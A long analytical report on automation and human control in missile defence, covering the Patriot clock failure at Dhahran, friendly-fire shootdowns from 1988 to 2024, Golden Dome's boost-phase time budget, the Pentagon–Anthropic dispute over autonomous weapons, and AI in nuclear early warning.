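GAO's figures imply the speed in the last line, but its text gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,680 m per second, which would make the shift about 575 m. Either shift was far too large for the computer to keep the target, which it lost once the shift reached half the width of the range gate. The gate was about 275 m across, since a shift of 55 m equalled 20 per cent of it.

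| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate | Share of the gate's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 250% |

The prediction used the interval between two times, so a slow clock alone should not have mattered much, because equal errors in both times would nearly have cancelled. But the mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had earlier added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the program. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

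The Army had designed Patriot to shoot at aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, so a battery would rarely have run long enough for the error to matter. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

On 11 February the Army learned from data recorded by Israeli Patriot crews that the gate had shifted 20 per cent after eight hours. American commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared recorders might shut the system down. The Army could have calculated by simple proportion that a battery would be unable to track incoming missiles after 20 hours, but it did not. It released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran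 on 26 February, the day after the attack.

No operating mode would have prevented this failure, because neither the computer nor the crew had a target to engage. Even a working battery might not have saved the soldiers, since experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot destroyed in that war.

### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, Fox News reported, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage.

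Patriot's role in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which fly towards a radar's signal. It was not supposed to fire at aircraft, so it could attack one only after a person or a machine had misidentified the aircraft as a missile.

The British aircraft, a Tornado, was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to a summary of the inquiry published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004, the Patriot computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, using very broad criteria that the Army had not adapted to the threat from Iraq. The battery queried the aircraft's identity and got no answer, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a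 neighbouring unit. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they thought they were under attack.

On 2 April a battery shot down an American F/A-18 after the system classified the aircraft's track as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the crew was ordered to make the launchers ready and did so without realising that the system was in automatic mode, so it fired. The officers had apparently meant to decide for themselves whether to fire.

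The Defense Science Board found three general problems. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share their data well, which left a battery "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but not for a war with nine missiles among 41,000 allied flights.

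Because of that ratio, a very accurate system can still be dangerous. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If they had two million, two fatal mistakes would be an error rate of one in a million. Yet the batteries shot at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

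### Automation bias in Patriot crews

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and to overlook what it does not flag. A crew with this bias may formally make the decisions but in practice follow the system.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, links the bias to an older observation that as systems become more automated, total errors fall but people cause a larger share of them. The larger share is weak evidence of bias, because it can rise without any change in how people behave. If machines make 90 errors and people make 10, and better machines cut the 90 to 10, the human share rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

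The evidence from Patriot is more direct. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, studied its crews after the 2003 shootdowns and described the results in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He found that they trusted the automation uncritically and lacked the experience to judge when it was wrong. Their training was mostly rehearsed drills, which taught them to react quickly and follow the system. He also argued that people are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and that giving them a button to press does not ensure that they supervise it. He wanted longer and harder training, and less automation where the situation allowed it.

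This is good evidence about how crews trained, but it does not measure how often they wrongly deferred to the system. The two shootdowns are the cases in which nobody stopped it. Operators may have rejected other false tracks among those 41,000 flights, but public reports seldom mention such decisions.

Trusting the computer was also more reasonable than it seems in hindsight. The computer had usually identified missiles correctly, and an operator who refused to fire at a real one might have let a chemical warhead through. Crews needed a reason to doubt a particular identification, such as conflicting information from a second sensor or headquarters, but they often couldn't get one because their connections were poor.

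Flight 655 does not fit the definition well. The ship's crew relied too much on one misleading code from a machine, but then disregarded the correct altitude on their consoles. Their main error was to trust one another's reports more than the display.

### Ukraine International Flight 752, January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for the United States to retaliate. The government left Tehran's airspace open. A few hours later a Revolutionary Guards crew fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's main airport. All 176 people on board died.

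According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation authority published in March 2021, the crew had moved their vehicle during the night and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported the target, but his message did not reach the coordination centre. He then fired without the order that the rules required.

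The Guards' air force commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Both men had reason to make the mistake sound unavoidable. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but it held senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open and considered Iran's explanation incomplete.

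Automation had a small part in this accident, since a person judged the track and fired. The system displayed a wrong direction as precisely as a right one. The broken communications link was more important. American air defence rules of 1957 let a local commander choose his state of readiness when communications failed. Iran's rule was safer as written, but it depended on a frightened man accepting that he might be letting a cruise missile through.

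### Friendly fire over the Red Sea and in the Iran war

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed its target seconds after both crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The ships were defending themselves against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. They had just shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, and had reports of more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

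The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis (American Homefront Project, 2025), but its crew still fired at their own side. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* summarises a 152-page Navy investigation that found the incident entirely avoidable. The investigators blamed miscommunication and oversights, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The crew fired both missiles within about two minutes, so lack of time also mattered. Like the crew of the Vincennes, they expected an attack and had too little help recognising an aircraft that was not part of it.

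The war with Iran that began in 2026 has produced more friendly fire, but so far no good evidence about automation. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggests that a fighter pilot, not a missile battery, was responsible. An F-16 was lost on 4 December after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the investigation is still under way.

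### Four kinds of failure

The accidents involved four kinds of failure, often in combination: a person or system misclassified a target, the system missed a real target, the crew deferred to the machine, or the people who could have corrected a mistake were out of contact. The table also gives a rough judgement of whether more time to decide would have helped.

| Case | Main failure | Contact with others | Would more time have helped? |
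|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew classified an airliner wrongly despite correct data | Airliner did not answer | Probably, if someone had checked the altitude |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Computer missed the target | Corrected software came a day late | No |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Computer classified it wrongly and the crew deferred | Only an indirect link to headquarters | Probably |
| American F/A-18, 2003 | System classified it wrongly and fired in automatic mode | Order to make launchers ready had an unintended effect | Probably, in a slower mode |
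| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator classified an airliner wrongly | Message did not get through | Yes |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Crew classified friendly jets wrongly | Miscommunication within the strike group | Probably |

Wrong classification is the most common failure, and both people and computers caused it, so removing automation would not eliminate it. Nor would it prevent an error like the one at Dhahran, which only testing, recorded data or a second radar could have revealed.

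The remedies can conflict. A rule that a crew must contact headquarters before firing would have saved Flight 752 if the operator had obeyed it, but it would leave a ship defenceless if an enemy jammed its radio before attacking. Better identification equipment does not have this drawback, so the Pentagon's failure to fix a fault it had seen in many exercises is harder to excuse.

### Interceptions that needed speed

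Accident reports do not count the people saved by fast defences. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile (1.6 km) of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. At 270 m per second, the missile was about six seconds from the ship. That was enough time for a sailor to press a button, but not to aim the gun by hand or check with anyone.

On the night of 13 April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, too many for any crew to calculate the interceptions by hand. The Israeli military said it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of them, though a few ballistic missiles hit an air base.

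These numbers don't show that every shot had to be automatic. The drones took hours to arrive, and pilots shot many of them down after long preparation. The ballistic missiles took about 12 minutes, which is enough time for an officer to approve a general order to fire but not to review each target carefully. Governments seldom publish which mode a crew was using, so outsiders can't count how many interceptions would have failed in a slower mode. The case for automatic fire is strongest when missiles appear close to a ship or arrive in large numbers, and weak when a single unidentified aircraft is ten minutes away.

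A commander can use this difference by choosing the mode that suits the threat, but must know which kind of battle is coming. In 2003 the Army prepared for a heavy missile attack, but its crews spent the war surrounded by friendly aircraft.

### What carries over to nuclear systems

All the mistaken shots at aircraft listed in the table came while the crew was fighting or expecting an attack, unlike most of the false nuclear alarms. This supports Sagan's worry about a false alarm during a crisis. The Vincennes crew had several minutes, accurate data and an officer who correctly raised doubts, but still convinced themselves that an airliner was diving at them. Nuclear warning officers might do better because they can compare independent sensors.

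Error rates from air and missile defences do not apply to nuclear early warning, because a Patriot radar tracking an aircraft at short range and a satellite looking for rocket exhaust make different mistakes. Nuclear attacks are also much rarer than conventional air and missile attacks, so the same error rate would make a far larger share of alarms false.

None of the shots in the table led to a wider war. This fits Eisenhower's view that a defensive mistake is less serious than mistaken retaliation, but the weapons were conventional and most of the victims were allies or civilians. These cases give little indication of how Russia would react if an American interceptor destroyed one of its satellites or test missiles during a crisis.

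The Gravely's narrow escape is a reason to automate ship defences but not nuclear retaliation, which can wait if enough weapons will survive an attack.

Patriot also illustrates the Office of Technology Assessment's point that large programs become dependable through use. The Army changed its software six times during the 1991 deployment as it learned how Scuds behaved. It found the clock error only because crews had used the system in a war and someone had recorded the data. The correction came too late for the soldiers at Dhahran.

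## Defending the United States against intercontinental missiles, from 2004 to Golden Dome

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Two years later it installed its first interceptors against intercontinental missiles since Safeguard closed. The interceptors are in silos in Alaska and California and are meant to hit a warhead as it coasts through space, which gives people several minutes to decide whether to fire.

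In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome. It is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles while their engines are still burning. These interceptors might have to fire little more than a minute after a missile's launch, so people would have much less time to decide whether to fire than they have with the older defence.

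### The interceptors in Alaska and California

The existing system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, can counter only a small number of long-range missiles, according to the Department of the Army's manual for the soldiers who run it, *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019). Each interceptor is a three-stage rocket carrying a "kill vehicle", a small spacecraft that finds the warhead with its own sensors and destroys it by colliding with it. Unlike Safeguard's interceptors, these carry no nuclear warheads, so releasing them does not permit nuclear use.

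Two crews of five run the system around the clock, one at Schriever in Colorado and one at Fort Greely in Alaska, where most of the silos are. Many of the soldiers belong to the National Guard. Either crew can take over if the other site fails. A missile defence officer connects them with Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending North America.

### Who may release them

The president has apparently given release authority to Northern Command in advance. Hensley, Caviness and colleagues (2015) made the clearest public statement of this in *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense*, a military journal article. They wrote that Strategic Command could not use the authority because the president had delegated it to Northern Command, and that the decision to engage had to come within minutes of a launch.

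The United States seems to have settled its policy on missiles aimed at its own territory before its policy on others. In July 2009 North Korea fired seven ballistic missiles over one weekend. Williams (2011) recalls in *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* that the government then had a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile heading for the United States, but none for shorter-range missiles heading elsewhere. The defence secretary and his commanders discussed the gap many times afterwards.

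The exact terms of the president's delegation are harder to establish. One passage in the 2019 manual mentions the commander of Northern Command and the release authority separately, as if they could be different people. A deputy or the defence secretary might hold the authority in some circumstances. The Army rewrote its general missile defence manual in 2023, partly because the command structure had changed, so the 2015 arrangement may have changed too.

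The government has not published the delegation or the criteria for engaging a missile, and both are presumably classified. Outsiders can't tell whether the authority covers a Russian or Chinese missile as well as a North Korean one, or whether the commander must try to reach the president first. Bundy's summary of the 1964 instructions covered both points for nuclear weapons, but the public could not read it for decades.

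According to the manual, commanders approve the rules of engagement during planning, with advice from lawyers. Everyone in the chain of command has to know the rules well because there will be no time to study them during an attack. Northern Command defines the engagement criteria. When a missile meets them, the crew asks for permission to fire, and the release authority grants it for that missile only.

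This is pre-authorisation, and the argument for it is that time is short, as it was in 1956. A midcourse interception might leave about seven minutes to decide, and staff might be able to reach the president in that time. But the call could use up the time a crew would need to fire, see a miss and fire again, so delegation probably does more to preserve a second shot than to make the first one possible.

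### What the crew and the software do

The fire-control software starts to plan an interception as soon as the sensors detect a missile and the computer predicts that it threatens a defended area. The software combines data from satellites, ships and radars, and directs where the radars look next. It then calculates how many interceptors to use and when to launch each one.

Under "weapons hold", the software sends no launch plans to the missile fields, and the interceptors cannot fire. Changing this to "weapons free" takes two soldiers at the same site, one to start the change and one to confirm it. The missile defence officer who passes on the permission cannot make the change alone. Soldiers also control the ground safety device, a panel of switches that can cut the link between the launch equipment and the interceptors.

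| Step | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|
| Detect and track the missile, predict its impact | Sensors and software |
| Check the engagement criteria | Crew |
| Permit fire against this missile | Release authority |
| Enter the permission | Two soldiers |
| Choose how many interceptors to fire | Software, following a plan that the crew can change |
| Choose the moment of launch | Software |
| Pick out the warhead from decoys and debris | Kill vehicle |

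After release, the software may hold an interceptor back until a radar has identified the warhead, and the crew can still intervene. A "cease fire" order stops further launches at a target but lets interceptors already in flight continue. A "hold fire" order, meant for emergencies, also requires the crew to stop interceptors in flight if technically possible.

According to the manual, the fire-control system "was designed to operate autonomously", so the Army chose to keep people in the loop through "management by exception", in which the software carries out the plan and soldiers step in when they want something different. The manual gives them a good reason to step in, since the software responds only to missiles it can detect and the crew may need to save interceptors for an attack that has not started. At four interceptors per missile, the 44 that the United States had in 2025 would be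 enough for only eleven missiles.

People are therefore in the loop for the decision to engage each missile, and on the loop for the number and timing of the shots. Safeguard's officers had less control, because they released the whole system at once. The difference comes from the size of the expected attack, since an officer can approve five engagements one by one but not five hundred.

The crew mostly confirms recommendations from the same software that tracks the missile, so its judgement is not fully independent of the machine. Patriot crews did the same in 2003, though this crew has more time and several kinds of sensor. The software also lets soldiers rehearse attacks and engineers feed in tests while the system remains on duty. In November 1979 NORAD's computers mixed a simulated attack with real warnings. If the same mistake happened here, the crew, the release authority and the two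 soldiers who enter the permission would each still have a chance to catch it before an interceptor left its silo.

### What Golden Dome is supposed to do

Trump's order called for a defence against all kinds of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force took charge of the programme in July 2025. He said then that his first task was to build a command-and-control network, and that interceptors in orbit were difficult but feasible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*.

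On 17 September 2026 he described narrower priorities. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing weapons and sensors to stop an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as lasers.

The space interceptors are still at an early stage. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that twelve companies had passed the first of four milestones in a prize competition. This milestone included sending data from sensors to interceptors and testing propulsion on the ground. Flight tests will begin in 2027. The Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes and would then decide whether to buy a full constellation.

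In April, Guetlein testified that Golden Dome would cost about $185 billion through 2035 (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would fully carry out Trump's order. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design. Part of the 2027 funding is in doubt because the Senate majority leader said in September that the bill meant to provide it was unlikely to pass.

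### The time available in the boost phase

The physicist Frederick Lamb (2026) notes in *The "Golden Dome"*, presented at an American Physical Society meeting, that the engines of a solid-fuel intercontinental missile typically burn for about 170 seconds. A missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150. A space defence probably could not fire in the first 45 seconds, even automatically, and would usually need another 30 seconds or more to confirm that the rocket was an intercontinental missile on an attack course.

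This gives a simple budget:

interceptor's flight time = 150 − 45 − time to assess and approve

With 30 seconds for assessment, the interceptor leaves at second 75 and has 75 seconds to reach the missile. Lamb calculates that the United States would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to defend the mainland, in theory, against a single missile, with one shot at each target. It would need 40,000 for ten missiles launched together.

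As with Brilliant Pebbles, the system needs many interceptors because most of them are out of reach when a missile rises. If 4,000 were spread evenly over the Earth, each would cover about 127,500 square km, roughly the area of England.

Deliberation makes the problem worse, because the area an interceptor can cover shrinks with the square of its flight time. Starting from Lamb's figure for 30 seconds, a rough rule for one missile is:

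interceptors needed = 4,000 × (75 ÷ flight time in seconds)²

| Time to assess and approve | Flight time left | Interceptors for one missile | Interceptors for ten missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 105 seconds | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 15 seconds | 90 seconds | 2,800 | 28,000 |
| 30 seconds | 75 seconds | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 45 seconds | 60 seconds | 6,250 | 62,500 |
| 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 11,100 | 111,000 |
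| 90 seconds | 15 seconds | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Waiting 31 seconds before firing instead of 30 would require about 110 more interceptors for each missile the defence was meant to stop, and waiting 61 seconds instead of 60 would require about 510 more. The 30 seconds in Lamb's example are for identifying the rocket, so a person's approval would probably need extra time. Giving an officer 15 more seconds to approve firing would add about 2,250 interceptors per missile.

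The rule is approximate, and the bottom rows are too optimistic because interceptors need time to accelerate. If the attacker's missile had to burn for the full 170 seconds, allowing a minute to decide would leave 65 seconds of flight and require about 5,300 interceptors instead of 11,100.

Lamb points out that an attacker could also shorten the time available for a decision by building missiles that burn out sooner. If a 120-second burn were enough to reach an American city, a constellation of 4,000 interceptors would have to fire 45 seconds after launch, leaving no time to assess anything. A defence that people could supervise when it was designed might therefore come to work only automatically, even if no one in Washington decided to change the human role.

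### Artificial intelligence and the human role

Officials and contractors have described the human role differently. In August 2025, Defense One (2025) quoted Wald, of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, who wanted to move people from in the loop to on the loop for fire control. In Wald's proposal, artificial intelligence would recommend interceptions, and two people could do the work of a dozen. Later that month, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reported that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, thought the command system would have to decide without human input.

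If Porter's view concerns the boost phase, it follows from the time budget above. It does not apply to all of Golden Dome, because crews have minutes to decide while a warhead from North Korea is coasting, and the crews in Alaska already approve each engagement. A large attack would still overwhelm them, even with the extra time in midcourse.

In his April testimony, Guetlein did not mention artificial intelligence or say who would approve a shot. By September he was more specific, saying that the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). That month Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior military leaders saw a key role for artificial intelligence in command and control.

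Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has given the most concrete examples. He told Pirate Wires, an online publication, that artificial intelligence might help tell missiles from decoys and choose a weapon suited to a missile's trajectory. He put the time available for a shot from orbit at 90 seconds, close to the 105 seconds between Lamb's earliest shot and the end of the burn. The missiles he was describing travel at five times the speed of sound and would take more than an hour and a half to cover 10,000 km, so the 90 seconds must be the time available to one kind of interceptor, not to the whole defence.

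Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, but they compare Guetlein's scale of automation to a slider and ask who would move it. Somebody has to decide that the threat has accelerated, and an adversary might learn what triggers the change. In 1957, American air defence addressed a similar problem with written rules naming the officers who could change a battery from "Weapons Tight" to "Weapons Free", but no comparable public rule exists for Golden Dome.

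They also write that the contracts so far have paid for sensors and interceptors but not for the rules that connect them. This may be too harsh. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the programme's first large tests were meant to check software and new links between sensors and weapons, and Guetlein has set up a group of companies to build the command system. But even if the links work, someone must still decide when a computer may use them.

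The two writers suggest Israel's civil defence as a model, because its computers can set off a public warning within seconds under rules written and rehearsed beforehand. The rehearsal is worth copying, but the comparison is weaker for firing interceptors, since a mistaken interception destroys another country's rocket, while a false siren only sends people to shelters for a few minutes.

Increasing automation in a crisis makes the defence fast enough, but it does so when mistakes are most dangerous, because each side is more likely to misread a launch and to treat the other's errors as deliberate. Crews also have to know which setting is active, and the Patriot crew that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 reportedly didn't know which setting their system was in.

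### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, quarrelled publicly over the same question in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic prohibited their use in fully autonomous weapons.

Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration's side said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

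Anthropic called this "patently false". A spokesman said every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed its models to support missile defence, and people familiar with its position said it had offered an exception for this purpose.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), an article from *The Washington Post*, describes the same meeting but places it in January and identifies the weapon as an intercontinental missile. According to a defence official, Amodei answered roughly that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic denied this too.

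No transcript is public, so nobody outside the meeting can establish what Amodei said. The accounts differ on the date and the weapon, which suggests that people were recalling the conversation loosely. Michael himself later gave Anthropic's account some support when he told Pirate Wires that the company had been amenable to automation in Golden Dome. His remark is consistent with Anthropic accepting missile defence in principle, but it does not rule out a clumsy answer in the meeting.

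Both reported positions imply that any permission to use Anthropic's model would have to be in the contract already, because nobody can telephone a company in the 90 seconds that Michael described. Anthropic says it offered such permission. The wider disagreement was about other autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Trump later ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael traced the dispute to a debate over Golden Dome and said the military was working on procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk.

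It is also unclear what Claude would have done in such an attack. Specialised software can calculate an interceptor's course far faster than a general-purpose language model, which seems better suited to planning or summarising information before a battle.

### How a missile defence could cause escalation

The most direct danger is shooting at a harmless rocket. In December 2012 North Korea put a satellite into orbit with the Unha-3, which Hensley and colleagues describe as a variation of one of the country's long-range missiles. The crews in Alaska could wait until such a rocket's engines stopped and then see whether it was going to land in the United States. John Foster promised Congress in 1970 that Safeguard would do the same.

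An interceptor in orbit cannot wait for that information. The predicted landing point keeps moving while the engines burn, and at second 75 even a missile aimed at America would fall far short if its engines failed. A satellite launcher or a test missile on a similar course could look much the same. China launches its astronauts from the Gobi Desert, in the same part of the country as some of its new missile silos, so a mistake there could kill a crew. Advance notice of launches would help if it reached the defence in time, but Norway's notice to Russia in 1995 did not.

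Lamb warns that so much automation and so little time would make mistaken shots more likely. He gives no probability, and nobody can calculate a reliable one before the sensors and software exist. As with SDI, testing the system on real launches with its weapons switched off could reduce the uncertainty, but mainly about mistakes in peacetime.

Even a justified interceptor launch could cause trouble if another country mistook it for an attack. If North Korea fired five missiles and the crews used four interceptors against each, Russian satellites might detect 20 large rockets rising from Alaska within minutes, some flying towards Asia. Russian officers would have reasons to doubt that this was an attack. Fort Greely has no nuclear missiles, an attack with only 20 rockets would be a strange way to begin a nuclear war, and the officers might know about the North Korean launch. But they would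 have to judge this during a nuclear crisis, perhaps before their radars had tracked anything.

An interceptor in orbit that can reach a missile in 75 seconds could probably also hit a satellite in low orbit. If one suddenly fired its engine, a rival might not be able to tell whether it was defending against a missile or attacking the rival's spacecraft. The rival would also have a strong reason to destroy the interceptors before launching its own missiles, and the United States would probably treat their destruction as the start of a war.

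The slowest way missile defence could lead to escalation is by changing a rival's plans. Suppose a country has 300 missiles, and an American first strike could destroy 270 of them. A shield able to stop ten missiles would hardly matter against all 300, but it would stop a third of the remaining 30. If the country thought the United States might be able to strike first, it might build more missiles or prepare to launch them on warning, even if it did not believe the United States wanted to strike.

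This fear seems premature, because by Lamb's figures stopping ten missiles would take 40,000 interceptors. Guetlein's stated priorities for 2028 are also less threatening to Russia and China than Trump's order was. But military planners have to prepare for what a rival may have in 15 years, as American planners did when they added warheads in case Soviet air defences could stop missiles. Guetlein told the Senate that Russia was fielding weapons designed to penetrate American defences, and gave this as a reason to build better ones.

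Geller argues that a defence could also calm a crisis by giving leaders time. The argument is strongest for a decapitation strike by a few missiles from a submarine, but it fails if the rival sees the defence as cover for an American first strike.

### Whether a mistaken shot costs less than a missed one

Supporters of automatic defence have a strong reply to worries about mistakes. A non-nuclear interceptor destroys one rocket, while a nuclear missile that gets through may destroy a city. The Eastport panel made a similar argument in 1985. If these were the only possible results, the defence should fire even when an attack was very unlikely.

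Let p be the probability that the rocket is attacking, and k the probability that the interceptor works. Let M be the harm if a real missile arrives, and F the expected harm of a mistaken shot. Firing is then better if:

p × k × M > (1 − p) × F

The answer depends mostly on F, which includes the chance that the mistake leads to nuclear war. Suppose such a war would be 100 times as bad as losing a city, and the interceptor works half the time.

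| Chance that a mistaken shot leads to nuclear war | Fire if the probability of an attack is above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% |

These figures are invented, and they leave out some harm on both sides. A missile that destroys a city could also start a war, which makes holding fire more dangerous. But stopping two or three missiles out of several hundred would barely reduce the harm of a full Russian attack.

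The reply is convincing for the interceptors in Alaska. By the time the crew asks to fire at a North Korean missile, sensors have tracked it for minutes and its predicted impact point is in the United States, so p is high. A mistaken interception in space would anger North Korea but probably wouldn't start a nuclear war.

The case for pre-authorisation is much weaker for a weapon in orbit over Russia or China. In peacetime almost every rocket launched from either country is harmless, so after one detection the probability p that it is part of an attack is tiny, and 30 seconds of tracking may not raise p enough to justify firing. In a crisis an attack is more likely, but a mistaken shot is also more likely to start a war, so firing requires a higher p. Missing a real missile may still be worse than hitting a harmless rocket, but the difference is no longer large enough to justify pre-authorisation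 on its own.

A rule could require the computers to wait until several missiles rise together before launching interceptors, which would keep a lone satellite launcher or test missile from being shot down. But it would also let through a single missile fired by accident, one of the few attacks that a constellation of 4,000 interceptors might be able to stop.

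## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review called for new nuclear command, control and communications systems, since much of the existing equipment dated from the Cold War. Engineers have been designing the replacements while artificial intelligence has advanced very quickly. The US government still promises that a person will decide on nuclear retaliation, but software may increasingly determine what information that person receives.

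### Where artificial intelligence is entering

Most published proposals concern early warning. Agahi describes several uses of machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the Space Force that would use each object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. Other programs might compare the infrared light from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect odd readings from a broken sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, wants software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss.

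These uses are sensible, but they would not have prevented the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which came from the computers that relayed the warnings, not from the sensors.

Accounts differ on how far the work has gone. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reassessed an article they wrote two years earlier. They think nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. The nuclear use they mention is cybersecurity for the command and communications network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative expressed more concern in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published that September, which says artificial intelligence already supports intelligence, targeting and advice to decision-makers.

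The two accounts are compatible. The equipment that carries a launch order may contain little artificial intelligence, while the people who use it rely on intelligence from military offices where such software is already common.

Software may also be used to predict launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) reports that the United States is adding artificial intelligence to systems for "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The article relies on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, so it is better evidence of official interest than of a working system.

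Using AI to predict launches looks more dangerous than using it to sort radar tracks. A missile in flight gives off heat and follows a path that a second sensor can check, but a decision to launch leaves no such physical evidence. Crews who drive mobile missiles out of their garages may be preparing an attack, or hiding the missiles because they fear one. If the United States bombed the missiles with conventional weapons after a mistaken prediction, it would not have broken any promise about human control of nuclear weapons, but the other country might still fire the missiles that survived.

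### How advice can shape a human decision

In Blair's timeline, the president gets a briefing of about a minute and has no time to examine the sensor data. If software has already discarded some tracks, rated the others and suggested a response, a person still gives the order but knows only what the software has passed on.

Better software can lead officers to trust alarms too much. In the earlier example, a sensor gave one false alarm a year, and an alarm had about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If new software removes nine in ten of the false alarms and never discards a real attack, that chance rises to about 9 per cent. But officers would see a false alarm only once in ten years, and many would never see one in their time on duty. They might think the next alarm far more likely to be real than it is, as Patriot crews trusted a system that nearly always worked.

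Combining data has a different drawback. If one program processes the data from two sensors, an error in the program could make both appear to show an attack, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence of one. Officers can guard against this by also checking each sensor's own data, as they did in 1979, but they may stop doing so if the combined picture is usually right.

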